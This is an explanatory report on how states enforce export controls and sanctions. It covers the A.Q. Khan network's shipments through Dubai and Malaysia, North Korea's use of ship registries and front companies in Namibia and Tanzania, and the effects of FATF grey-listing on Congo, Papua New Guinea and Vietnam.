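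Dubai did not effectively control transit and re-export. Its customs agency advertised that traders could send goods through "without any hassles", according to *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007) by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group. The group documented diversions through the Emirates going back to 1982, when a German dealer sent 70 tons of heavy water from China to Dubai and relabeled it before sending it on, mostly to India. In the mid-1990s Tahir shipped two containers of used centrifuges through Dubai to Iran for about $3 million, which an Iranian delivered in cash in two briefcases. Most of the equipment found in Libya also passed through Dubai, some of it more than once.

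Dubai attracted traders partly by making re-export easy, and a shortage of staff or money is a poor explanation for its record on export controls. In 2003, despite a protest from Washington, customs officials there let 66 American electrical switches, which can be used in nuclear weapons, go to a businessman with ties to Pakistan's military. The officials may have had no legal power to stop the switches, but a government able to build one of the world's largest ports could have passed a law giving them that power. The United States did little to penalize Dubai because it kept troops in the Emirates and was about to deliver 80 fighter aircraft.

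Brokering was the hardest part of the network's activity to prosecute. Tahir was a Sri Lankan living in Dubai who bought goods in Malaysia for a customer in Libya, so a state that wanted to prosecute him needed a law on brokering, and possibly one that covered acts abroad. Laws covering acts abroad were still uncommon years later. Gibson and Shirazyan (2012), in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, examined the 2010 matrices of 179 states and found that only 51 applied any of their laws on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to acts abroad, and only 43 did so for nuclear weapons.

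Malaysia had no law under which to charge Urs Tinner for his work in Shah Alam, but Switzerland could charge him under its War Material Act. The act covers Swiss citizens and residents who help make nuclear weapons in another country, if doing so violates a treaty that Switzerland has joined.

### Unused laws and loopholes elsewhere

Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to control exports of nuclear goods, but neither properly enforced its export laws. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership helped the network. Companies in other member countries could sell to Turkish and South African firms with almost no checks on how the goods would be used, because their governments assumed that a fellow member would control the goods after the sale.

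In South Africa, engineers built a large part of an enrichment plant for Libya at a workshop in Vanderbijlpark. After the ship BBC China was stopped, one member of the network allegedly texted that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", according to the Mail & Guardian (2006). Nobody destroyed the equipment, and police seized it in September 2004. South Africa already had laws that covered this work, and one of the engineers later admitted breaking its weapons of mass destruction act and its nuclear energy act, Expatica (2008) reported.

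Countries with more experienced licensing officials had loopholes too. A Swiss company supplied centrifuge parts with the government's approval because Switzerland banned only the export of complete centrifuges (Wagner, 2025, *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*). According to TIME (2011), prosecutors could not charge a British businessman in the network because British customs had approved his sales. He denies knowing that the goods were for enrichment.

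The Malaysian police made a similar point in their defence. Most of the middlemen they identified were Europeans, from countries that had joined the agreements Malaysia had not. This was partly an excuse, but the payments support it. A Swiss court heard evidence that the Tinner family received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir. At the exchange rates of the time, that was roughly four or five times the value of SCOPE's whole order, which was about 13 million ringgit. The family's total covers several years and includes the cost of the goods they supplied, so this is not a comparison of profits.

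### What happened to the people involved

Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that more than 50 people played important parts in the network. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted six of them over the Libyan project.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Germany | Five and a half years (2008), of which he served two |
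| Gerhard Wisser, engineer | South Africa | 18 years, suspended (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges, Wisser's employee | South Africa | Guilty plea (2008), no time in prison after sentencing |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months (2012), already served |
| Marco Tinner, Urs's brother | Switzerland | 41 months (2012), already served |
| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Switzerland | Two years, suspended (2012) |
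| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge, about four years in detention |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon and house arrest until 2009 |

Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports the Swiss sentences. In a separate case over exports to Pakistan, a Dutch court sentenced the trader Henk Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended (Slijper 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*).

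All six convictions came in countries that already had an applicable law. Malaysia had none, yet it held Tahir under an internal security law for about twice as long as Lerch was in custody. Detention without charge is a bad substitute for an export control act because it gives other traders no rule to follow and produces no public evidence about who else was involved.

Even countries with good laws struggled to prosecute members of the network. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reported that the terms of Lerch's extradition from Switzerland prevented Germany from trying him for treason. The German court also could not establish that he knew he was helping Libya's weapons programme. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to testify, and German law did not allow his written statement as evidence. American and British intelligence agencies were reluctant to share their information.

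The Swiss government nearly caused the case against the Tinners to collapse. They had worked for the CIA since at least 2003, and the United States pressed Switzerland not to prosecute them. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered about 900,000 files destroyed, and prosecutors could rebuild the case only because copies had survived elsewhere. A universal duty to pass laws would not have fixed any of these problems, because they all arose in states that already had the necessary laws and lawyers.

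### How long the new laws took

The United States first proposed resolution 1540 in September 2003, shortly before it seized the cargo, although the network is often given as the reason for the resolution. Khan's exposure helped the proposal advance. In February 2004 President George W. Bush called for the resolution as part of his response to the network, and the Security Council adopted it in April. The resolution extended export controls to every state. Previously, these controls had depended on a state joining a suppliers' club.

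The UAE passed its export control law, Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, three years and four months later. The law covered re-export, transshipment and brokering, as well as unlisted goods that a trader knew were for weapons, according to WAM's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007). The committee meant to run the system did not exist until 2009, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020).

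The timing suggests foreign pressure mattered. In February 2007, the US Commerce Department proposed a special category for countries where goods were likely to be diverted, with tighter licensing for American exports to them. The Wisconsin Project urged the department to list the UAE among the first. The Emirati export control law came six months after the proposal, although officials may well have started drafting it earlier.

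The UAE's current export control law, *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021*, closes most of the gaps that Tahir used. It applies in the free zones and lets officials seize unlisted goods on suspicion. It also requires permits for brokers and for listed goods passing through a UAE port, whether they change ships there or stay on board. According to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*, the detailed rules came in 2024, twenty years after resolution 1540.

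The penalties may be too light to deter a large deal. A company faces a fine of at most two million dirhams (about $545,000), less than a fifth of what Iran paid for the two containers in the 1990s. Courts can also imprison the people responsible, confiscate the goods and close the company, so deterrence depends on whether they use those powers.

Malaysia took twice as long to bring its Strategic Trade Act into force, on 1 January 2011, more than seven years after the seizure, and the act gave the country its first controls based on the international suppliers' lists, according to Conventus Law (2017). Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) has separate clauses on transit and transshipment, brokering, unlisted goods and acts abroad. By 2021, Singapore and the Philippines were the only other ASEAN members with export control laws that covered crimes committed abroad, according to The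 Star's *Integrated controls on shipment of strategic goods* (2021).

With this act, prosecutors could probably have charged Tahir and Urs Tinner, but it might not have stopped the shipments. This is because a factory has to recognise that its product is on the list before it applies for a permit, and the catch-all clause works only if the exporter suspects something or the authorities warn it.

### Are the new laws used?

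Malaysia publishes more about this than many states do. Its officials approved 1,449 permits in 2011 and 2,997 in 2023 (Abd Aziz 2024, *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates*), so they are applying the law. But 2,965 of the 2023 permits were for exports. Only three were for transit and 29 for transshipment, down from 264 transshipment permits in 2018. Malaysia's ports transfer millions of containers between ships every year, so either very few contain controlled goods or many shippers don't apply for permits.

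NTI, an American research organisation, described Malaysia's new export control system as slow to start and its transshipment controls as lax. It counted at least six American prosecutions since August 2008 connected with illegal trade through Malaysia.

More recently, Malaysia has used the catch-all clause against a suspected proliferation network involving a 52-metre crew boat, the Safir Kish 4, and has extended the clause to advanced AI chips, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The boat case began with shared intelligence, much like the seizure at Taranto. Since 2022, officials have been able to settle offences for a payment if the public prosecutor agrees, as Singapore Customs' *STA 2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) shows. This is quicker than a trial but makes enforcement harder for outsiders to judge.

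Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) still has trouble keeping experienced staff. Its *Regulatory Updates* (2025) lists difficulties that include job rotation, which moves officials away once they have learned the work, and using customs data to find suspicious shipments. The ministry had hoped to bring a revision of the act into force on 1 January 2026, but the revision had no fixed date by November 2025. Malaysia is an upper-middle-income country with 15 years of practice, so a poorer state starting now should expect at least as much trouble.

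Much of the public evidence on the UAE's enforcement comes from abroad. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department added 32 names to its list of restricted foreign buyers, with entries in the UAE, Turkey, Singapore, China, India, Iran and Taiwan, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). Such listings show where American officials suspect diversion but give little indication of how many shipments Emirati officials stopped. Large trading centres will also attract some smugglers however good their laws are. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *A Strategic Challenge*, studied 31 countries linked to restricted trade with Russia and found weaknesses even in those with strong controls.

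## How has North Korea used weak enforcement to evade sanctions?

North Korea has earned foreign currency in countries where officials did not check who owned a ship, who controlled a construction firm or who had opened a bank account. Some of those officials lacked the staff or information to check, while others worked for governments that were North Korea's customers. China, which has plenty of staff and information, had the largest share of the recorded activity.

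The UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between October 2006 and December 2017, and they still bind every UN member, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first covered heavy weapons, missile technology and some luxury goods. In 2009 the Council banned all North Korean arms exports and military training. It extended the bans to statues in 2016 and overseas workers in 2017. In 2009 it also created a Panel of Experts, which questioned governments, visited some of them and published its findings.

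### How much evasion, and where?

RAND researchers Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) mapped North Korea's evasion network in *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, drawing mainly on 12 years of the Panel's reports. They found evasion in close to 140 countries, with the most activity in Asia, followed by Africa and Europe. China and Russia accounted for just over half of the activities that the UN detected between 2010 and 2022.

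RUSI's *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea*, by former Panel member Aaron Arnold, describes a similar database of nearly 6,000 people, companies, ships and events from the Panel's reports. Just over 30% of the entries have a substantial connection to China, and low-income and lower-middle-income countries account for nearly 30%. These figures don't really show the clear trend that Arnold sees among poorer countries, because the two income groups contain about 80 countries, or some 40% of the UN's members, which is more than their share of the entries. Without China, they would account for about 43% of the remaining entries, roughly in line with their share of countries.

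The Panel may have missed more in poor countries, because it depended on what governments and journalists told it. Poor countries do have weaker laws. Arnold notes that 90% of low-income countries and 55% of lower-middle-income ones fail the FATF's Recommendation 7, which calls for freezing the assets of people and companies under UN sanctions for weapons proliferation.

### Ships, statues, bank accounts and workers

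A merchant ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it, and open registries accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. The UN Panel of Experts (2016) listed 13 foreign-flagged ships connected to Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean company that the UN had sanctioned in July 2014. One of them joined Palau's registry five weeks after the sanctions. The crews on such ships included a political secretary, and portraits of North Korea's leaders hung in the officers' quarters. A registry clerk may see only the paperwork and miss these signs, which an inspector on board could have noticed.

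North Korea's construction business was more visible. By early 2017, Mansudae Overseas Projects, part of a North Korean art studio, had supplied statues and monuments to at least 15 African states, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2017). Most of this was probably legal, because the Security Council did not ban North Korean statues until November 2016. But Mansudae also worked with KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer, and sometimes served as a front for it.

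Other North Korean companies repaired ageing Soviet-type weapons. In *North Korea and the liberation of Southern Africa, 1960-2020*, Van der Hoog (2024) describes a €10.49 million contract to repair and upgrade Tanzania's air defences and a $6 million contract in Mozambique that included tanks.

North Koreans have used front companies and bank accounts to collect their earnings. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, two businessmen set up a local construction company and opened a dollar account at a local bank. Official documents recorded them only as "Korea" (van der Hoog, *Defying United Nations Sanctions*, 2022). European banks missed similar signs when a North Korean diplomat opened more than a dozen accounts in the names of relatives and front companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

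North Korea's overseas workers also earned money for the state. In December 2017 the Council gave governments 24 months to send home any North Korean earning income on their territory. Before then, North Koreans may have worked even on military projects in Europe. The UN Panel of Experts (2018) obtained a document under which a Polish shipyard was to employ a "Group of Koreans" in 2014 on several projects, including the hull of a Danish warship. The shipyard denied that any North Koreans had worked on the hull.

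### Namibia's munitions factories

Namibia's ruling party, SWAPO, received North Korean help in its fight for independence. Once in power, it hired Mansudae to build a cemetery for war heroes, the president's office and a history museum. Between 2002 and 2005, before any UN sanctions applied, a Mansudae subsidiary also helped build a munitions factory in Windhoek.

In 2010, a year after the Council banned North Korean military services, Mansudae began building a second munitions factory at Oamites with North Korean workers. KOMID supplied key components. In October 2012, boxes stencilled with a KOMID contract number reached the port of Walvis Bay, and a KOMID document listed the Namibian Defence Force as the recipient.

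Namibia told the Panel that it knew of no link between Mansudae and KOMID. The people expecting those boxes probably knew of one, although the diplomats who answered the Panel's letters may not have. In March 2016, a week after the government rejected the Panel's findings, deputy prime minister Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah confirmed that North Koreans had built an arms factory in Windhoek, according to Defense News' *Namibia confirms North Korean built arms and ammunition factory* (2016). She repeatedly said that military cooperation had ended in 2005, the Mail & Guardian reported, but the Panel had confirmed that North Koreans were working at a military base in August 2015. President Hage Geingob defended the relationship by recalling the liberation struggle.

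In June 2016, three months after the Council tightened sanctions through resolution 2270, Namibia announced that it was ending its business with both companies, but it took more than a year to wind up the contracts. In October 2017 the Panel's coordinator, Hugh Griffiths, complained that Namibia had not answered specific questions for over a year, while a Namibian official insisted that the contracts were over (Africanews, *Namibia denies claims that it is maintaining ties with North Korea*, 2017). That year, 242 North Koreans left Namibia.

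Mansudae auctioned its vehicles and equipment in June 2017. The UN Panel of Experts later found that at least one bus was paid for and transferred a month after the UN had sanctioned Mansudae, when Namibia should have frozen the company's property. Another company, Qingdao Construction, took over the remaining 37 million Namibian dollars of work on a contract worth 62.5 million. The United States had sanctioned Qingdao ten days earlier for supporting North Korea. Those sanctions did not bind Namibia, but the choice suggests that nobody had vetted Qingdao carefully.

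Low capacity only partly explains this. Namibia had passed a law on terrorism and proliferation in 2014, while the Oamites project was still under way. The government could also trace money when the Panel asked. It reported that Mansudae had withdrawn cash for workers to carry home, and bank documents showed a request for $280,000, divided equally among 14 employees. The government had enough information to investigate its own supplier but little reason to do so until the Panel's findings became public.

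Van der Hoog credits public exposure with helping to persuade Namibia to cut its ties with North Korea. This fits the enforcement view well, but Namibia also cited resolution 2270 when it announced its decision. Publicity and stricter rules came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

### Tanzania's ship registry

Tanzania had a different problem, because a private company could issue its flag. Philtex, a Dubai-based company, managed the international ship registry of Zanzibar, Tanzania's semi-autonomous islands. In August 2012 it emerged that Philtex had allegedly given Tanzanian flags to Iranian oil tankers that the registry had already struck off. The authorities apparently didn't know, according to RUSI's *Flagging down North Korea on the High Seas*.

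Outsourcing lets a state with few maritime officials run a ship registry and earn fees. But the company that checks the ships may also profit from accepting them, so the government needs officials who can check the company. Tanzania had clear warning of this risk in 2012 but kept its registry open to foreign ships.

In 2016 nearly 50 ships owned by or linked to North Korea switched to the Tanzanian flag, mostly within three months, according to NK News' *Nearly 50 North Korea-linked ships reflag as Tanzanian*, which drew on shipping databases and port inspection records. The reflagging began in March, the month the Security Council passed resolution 2270. Some of the ships belonged to companies that another registry had recently struck off, according to Splash247's *North Korean ships are reflagging in Tanzania*. A link to North Korea does not prove that a ship broke sanctions, but so many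 transfers in so short a time should have prompted a check.

Tanzania closed the registry to foreign ships in January 2018, more than five years after the Philtex affair. Closure is a blunt remedy that costs the state its fees, but it suits a government with few inspectors because they no longer have to trace each foreign ship's owner. A lack of inspectors is unlikely to explain the whole delay, since Tanzania's armed forces were reportedly buying repairs from North Korea during the same period, although different officials may have handled the two matters.

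Closing one registry also does little to stop the ships, which can register under another flag. Panama once removed 20 ships over their ties to North Korea, and several soon reappeared under Sierra Leone's flag. Sierra Leone then said it was investigating, according to NK News' *Sierra Leone says it is investigating North Korea-linked ships*. RUSI expects ships to keep changing flags this way as long as open registries are profitable.

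Very small states can more plausibly say they did not know. The Korea Times (2023) reported that officials in Niue, a Pacific island state, said smugglers had abused their registry and that two ships had shown no sign of North Korean links when they registered. The neighbouring Cook Islands removed three ships from its registry between January 2020 and April 2021. Since 2017 the Council has required states to deregister any ship that they have "reasonable grounds" to believe took part in banned activity. A small registry will often have such grounds only if someone else investigates the ship.

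### Could not, or would not?

Van der Hoog gives three reasons why governments in southern Africa kept dealing with North Korea: old loyalties, a need for cheap repairs and weak enforcement. Only weak enforcement is a shortage of capacity in the usual sense. The need for cheap repairs reflects a shortage of money, and armies with Soviet-era tanks have few other places to get them repaired. An Ethiopian minister said North Korea charged half as much as China. Better customs training would not remove that incentive, but a donor could offer another repair contract. On loyalty, Young (2021) argues in *North Korea in Africa* that outsiders underrate the shared history of anticolonialism.

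Uganda first relied on a disputed reading of the sanctions and then complied with them selectively. It initially told the Panel that it understood the sanctions to allow North Koreans to train its police. After resolution 2270, it said it would not renew two police contracts involving 45 North Koreans. But it kept a contract for training air force pilots and technicians until March 2018, although the Panel had told it that this was a violation. By then Uganda clearly knew the rule, and it had disclosed the contract in its own report to the UN.

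Richer countries also misread the sanctions at first. After photographs showed an Austrian-made cable car at a North Korean resort, Austria told the Panel in March 2016 that it did not think EU rules on luxury goods covered ski lifts. The EU added ski lifts to its list within a month. A state with few legal drafters might have agreed to such a change just as readily but taken years to make it.

Officials may also fear what will happen if they enforce the rules. Two auditors revealed that a Congolese bank held the accounts of the two North Korean businessmen. In 2020 a court in Kinshasa sentenced both to death, after they had fled to Europe. Other bank employees in Congo will have noticed, and training on sanctions would not reassure them.

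Some African governments chose to comply. In 2014, Botswana cut ties with North Korea after a UN inquiry into human rights abuses there. Sudan left the Panel's questions about its military industry unanswered for years, and in November 2018 it denied that the industry had dealt with KOMID. Just over five weeks later, it gave the Panel contracts with a KOMID front company, including one for rocket parts. Governments change their minds for many reasons, but Sudan's case shows that a government that doesn't answer the Panel's questions may still be able to.

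The evidence on China points to a lack of will. In 2020, American ships recorded 555 shipments of banned goods, mostly coal, from North Korea to China, according to Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion*. The United States is not a neutral observer, but China has the coastguard and customs officers to stop coal ships that foreigners can see from the sea. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alleged Sanctions Violations of UNSC Resolutions on North Korea for 2019/2020* does not list China as having acted to remedy any of its alleged violations.

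Weak states gave North Korea ship registrations, customers and bank accounts, but their weak enforcement does not account for most of the evasion. Even if every African state had enforced the sanctions perfectly, the activity in China and Russia, which made up over half of what the UN detected, could still have continued.

### After the Panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April 2024 (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). That October, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. They are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

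The team's first report, in 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and remote IT workers, whose foreign wages help fund the North Korean government. The team estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency from January to September 2025, after $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). A single theft from the Bybit exchange accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 figure. In January 2026 the United States updated the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

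The Bybit theft was worth more than a hundred times the Tanzanian air defence contract. Statues and tank repairs now look like a minor source of income, and tighter enforcement in Namibia or Tanzania would do little about hacking. But thieves have to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods, so countries that supervise their financial firms poorly may remain useful to them. The older methods could also recover. The Panel predicted in 2024 that North Korea would send many more workers abroad as its border reopened after the pandemic.

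The monitoring team can gather good evidence. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the team's second report one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activity. But the team has no mandate from the Security Council, and its members are all rich countries allied with or close to the United States. North Korea calls the team illegal, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. More seriously, governments such as Zimbabwe's, which already see sanctions as a Western tool for regime change, may feel free to ignore the team's letters. They often ignored the Panel's letters too, but the Panel could report in a UN document that they hadn't replied.

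The UN sanctions committee, which would add names to the list, still exists, but as of 2023 the Council had adopted no new listings for five years, according to Arnold. The committee still had no chair for 2026 when Security Council Report published its August forecast. Fewer than 5% of the people, companies and ships in the Panel's reports were on the UN's list, so a bank or registry that checks only the list will miss nearly all of them.

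The Panel's reports filled some of that gap because anyone could read them without an intelligence service or a subscription. But they were hard to use. They often totaled more than 300 pages a year and had no standard format, and commercial screening databases left out many of the names. Publication also did not stop the traffic. In 2022 the Panel wrote that the same networks and ships generally continued "unhindered" in the same places.

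Low-capacity states have therefore lost a source of warnings that many probably underused. They have also lost an official body to tell them whether a contract broke the rules, as the Panel did for Uganda and Angola. A ship registry such as Niue's can still search the Panel's old reports for a ship's name, but those reports won't cover a vessel that North Korea acquired last year.

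## Does grey-listing build capacity?

Grey-listing gets ministers' attention, and several governments have responded by giving neglected agencies more staff and money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo did so and left the list on 30 October 2026. But half of the jurisdictions on the list in June 2026 had left it before, and South Sudan has made little progress in five years. The pressure seems to work only when a government has a reason to mind being listed and enough officials to carry out its action plan.

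### Onto the list and off it

U4 describes how a country gets onto the list under the rules that applied to everyone now on it, and the FATF's public statements show how it gets off:

1. Assessors publish a poor evaluation, and the FATF's International Co-operation Review Group takes up the case. The group can also review a country that stays out of its regional body, holds up publication of its evaluation, or worries a member because of some specific risk.
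2. The country has a year, called the observation period, to fix the main problems.
3. If it hasn't fixed enough of them, the FATF can list it at one of its three yearly plenary meetings. The government makes a "high-level political commitment" to an action plan with deadlines.
4. The government reports on its progress, usually before each plenary, and the FATF publishes the items that are still open.
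5. Once the FATF judges the plan substantially complete, assessors visit to check that the reforms have begun and are continuing, and that the government is still committed to them. If they are satisfied, the FATF can remove the country at its next plenary.

Grey-listing carries no sanctions. When the FATF issued its *grey list* (2026) on 19 June, it did not even ask banks to make extra checks on customers from the 22 jurisdictions named. The FATF decides by consensus, so any of its 39 members can in effect block a decision. Some critics cited by U4 say that countries represented only through a regional body have too little influence.

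Waiting for the visit can keep a country on the list for many years. The FATF decided in June 2014 that Yemen and Syria had carried out their action plans, but the security situation has kept assessors out, so both were still on the list twelve years later. Insisting on a visit is reasonable. The FATF credited Yemen with a fully operational financial intelligence unit three months before rebels took the capital, and nobody should assume that the unit still works. But a bank can learn very little from the list about either country's present system.

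### Who the 2024 reform spares

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to relieve the pressure on the poorest countries. According to FATF (2024), a country that does badly enough in its evaluation will get priority for review if it meets any one of three tests:

- It is a member of the FATF.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and its financial sector has more than two banks.
- Its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits).

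The earlier size threshold was $5 billion, according to U4. Countries that the UN lists as least developed will not get priority, whatever their size, unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing. Even then, they can have two years of observation instead of one.

The FATF expects that these rules could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. The rules apply only from the new round of evaluations, which most poor countries will reach late. Seven of the 22 jurisdictions on the list in June 2026 were least developed countries: Angola, Congo, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Under the new rules, the FATF would have had to agree that each posed a significant risk before listing it. It might well have agreed about Congo, where armed groups profit from smuggled gold.

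The reform suggests that the FATF doubted whether listing very poor countries was worthwhile. If pressure builds capacity, though, the exempt countries will now have less pressure to do so. The FATF says the change will contribute to better support for them, but new criteria do not themselves fund staff. Tom Keatinge, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wanted the FATF to go further and hold international financial centres to higher standards.

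### What listing costs

The largest estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Many other factors affect capital flows, including American interest rates and a country's growth and credit rating. Kida and Paetzold chose which of these to control for using lasso, a machine-learning technique that sets the weight of variables that add little to zero.

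They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country. They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a drop that lasted one quarter would equal about 1.9% of a year's output. In their charts, inflows fall sharply and then rebound. They also found signs that a little of the missing money had moved to informal channels, which is the opposite of what the FATF wants.

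Earlier researchers had mostly found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold report that Kudrle saw little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and that Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries. Collin and colleagues counted monthly payments over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

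A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), falls in between. It estimates that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, a sixth to a third of the IMF figure. Comparing flows just before and just after the list's publication, Lagarda and Verastegui found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimates differ from the IMF's partly because the two studies define the effect differently. Banks often react while an evaluation is still under way, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude that reaction.

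The two studies imply a loss of between $260 million and $1.5 billion in a quarter for an economy that produces $80 billion a year, roughly the size of Congo's. Neither figure is a reliable guide to Congo. Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect mainly in developing economies that are open to foreign trade and capital. Kida and Paetzold had to leave out many countries, probably including most of the poorest, because they lack quarterly GDP figures.

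Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. They think this is because foreign banks face fixed costs in rebuilding relationships they have ended. Finishing the plan won't undo all the damage, so countries have a stronger incentive to avoid being listed than to get off the list once they are on it.

### Bankers as enforcers

The political scientist Julia Morse explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* how a list that carries no sanctions can lead governments to change their laws. Banks and investors use the list as a quick guide to risk and cut their business with the countries on it, so governments pass the laws needed to get off the list. Morse calls this "market enforcement".

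In an earlier study, Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than others. According to Kida and Paetzold, she also estimated that listing cut inflows of bank money by around 15% to 16%, although the FATF had listed only ten of the 39 countries in that part of her data.

Market pressure should be most effective at changing laws. Banks can see that a country is on the list but can't tell whether its detectives have improved, so they reward whatever gets the country removed. The pressure will therefore build capacity only if the action plan demands it. This could explain why the researchers who scored the FATF's attention to each economy found that it was associated with better laws but had little correlation with better results.

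### Congo's plan, item by item

The FATF grey-listed Congo, Mozambique and Tanzania in October 2022 (regreport.info, *Global task force revises list of countries under increased monitoring*, 2022). Congo's finance minister, Doudou Fwamba, says the country carried out 23 measures (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). The FATF groups these measures under five headings.

Congo had to finish a national assessment of its risks and adopt a strategy based on it. Both tasks are mostly writing, and foreign consultants can do much of it.

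Next, Congo had to name a supervisor for every type of non-financial business that the standards cover, such as casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious stones. A decree can do that in a day, but Congo also had to develop and carry out a plan for supervising these businesses, which takes inspectors. In its statement, the FATF credits Congo with doing this but does not give the number of inspections.

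The item on the financial intelligence unit is the best evidence that listing built capacity. It required Congo to give the unit adequate resources and improve its analysis of individual cases and wider trends. That takes money for salaries, which few finance ministers would otherwise find for an office unknown to most voters.

Congo also had to strengthen the agencies that investigate and prosecute money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF's summary for Congo doesn't mention cases, though the 23 measures may have included requirements about them. Côte d'Ivoire, which left the list on the same day, had to show a sustained increase in the number of investigations and prosecutions.

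The last item was to show that Congo effectively freezes the assets of terrorists and weapons proliferators. The two North Korean businessmen's dollar account had shown that this was a weakness. But none of the five headings covers protection for whistleblowers such as the two auditors who were sentenced to death after exposing that account.

In June 2026 the FATF judged Congo's plan substantially complete but warned that a public health emergency might delay the assessors' visit. The assessors went in September, and the FATF removed Congo from the grey list at the end of October. Mozambique and Tanzania had both left the list by June.

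A country can leave the grey list without good ratings on the FATF's 40 Recommendations, because the visiting assessors check its action plan, which covers only the most serious problems. In January 2025, more than two years after its listing, Congo had satisfactory ratings for only seven of the 40, though later reviews may have raised that number. Joël Makangu, a Congolese banker working in Belgium, warned the day after Congo's removal that the FATF could list it again if the reforms did not hold up in daily practice, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Liste grise du GAFI* (2026).

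### Papua New Guinea and Vietnam

Papua New Guinea joined the grey list in February 2026, 17 months after its evaluation. In those months it got an anti-corruption authority running, worked on a national risk assessment and automated its notices to agencies and firms about changes to UN sanctions. If pressure produced these gains, it came from the threat of listing.

The seven items in its plan look harder. The government must understand its risks better and endorse a national strategy, improve supervision of banks and other risky businesses, and train officials on proliferation sanctions. It must also correct its laws, including its money-laundering and terrorist-financing offences. The remaining three items require more money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, more seizures of criminal property, and more requests to other countries for help in tracing property abroad. A cabinet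 can endorse a strategy quickly, but each extra prosecution takes detectives and lawyers away from other work.

Papua New Guinea chose not to report on its progress in June 2026, so there is no public assessment of it yet. It is not one of the least developed countries, so the exemption in the 2024 reform would not have covered it. Under the new rules, its priority for review would depend on whether its financial sector exceeded $10 billion.

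Vietnam has many more officials than Congo and a far bigger economy, yet it has been slower to finish its plan. After the FATF listed Vietnam in June 2023, the government promised 17 actions over two years, according to Nguyen's *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list*. The listing clearly had attention at the top of the government. That October, deputy prime minister Le Minh Khai called for drastic measures to get off the list within the two years, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*.

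All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025, but ten items were still open in June 2026, including flaws in the offence of money laundering. Only 16 of the country's 40 ratings for laws were satisfactory in 2025, according to FATF's *Vietnam's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025). Assessors re-examined Vietnam's rules on company ownership and on its financial intelligence unit but found too little progress to raise either rating.

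A week after the FATF's June 2026 statement, another deputy prime minister signed a new national action plan, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026). In July the government revised its rules on company ownership and customer checks, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam introduces special policies to strengthen anti-money laundering framework* (2026). But in October the FATF warned Vietnam about its slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

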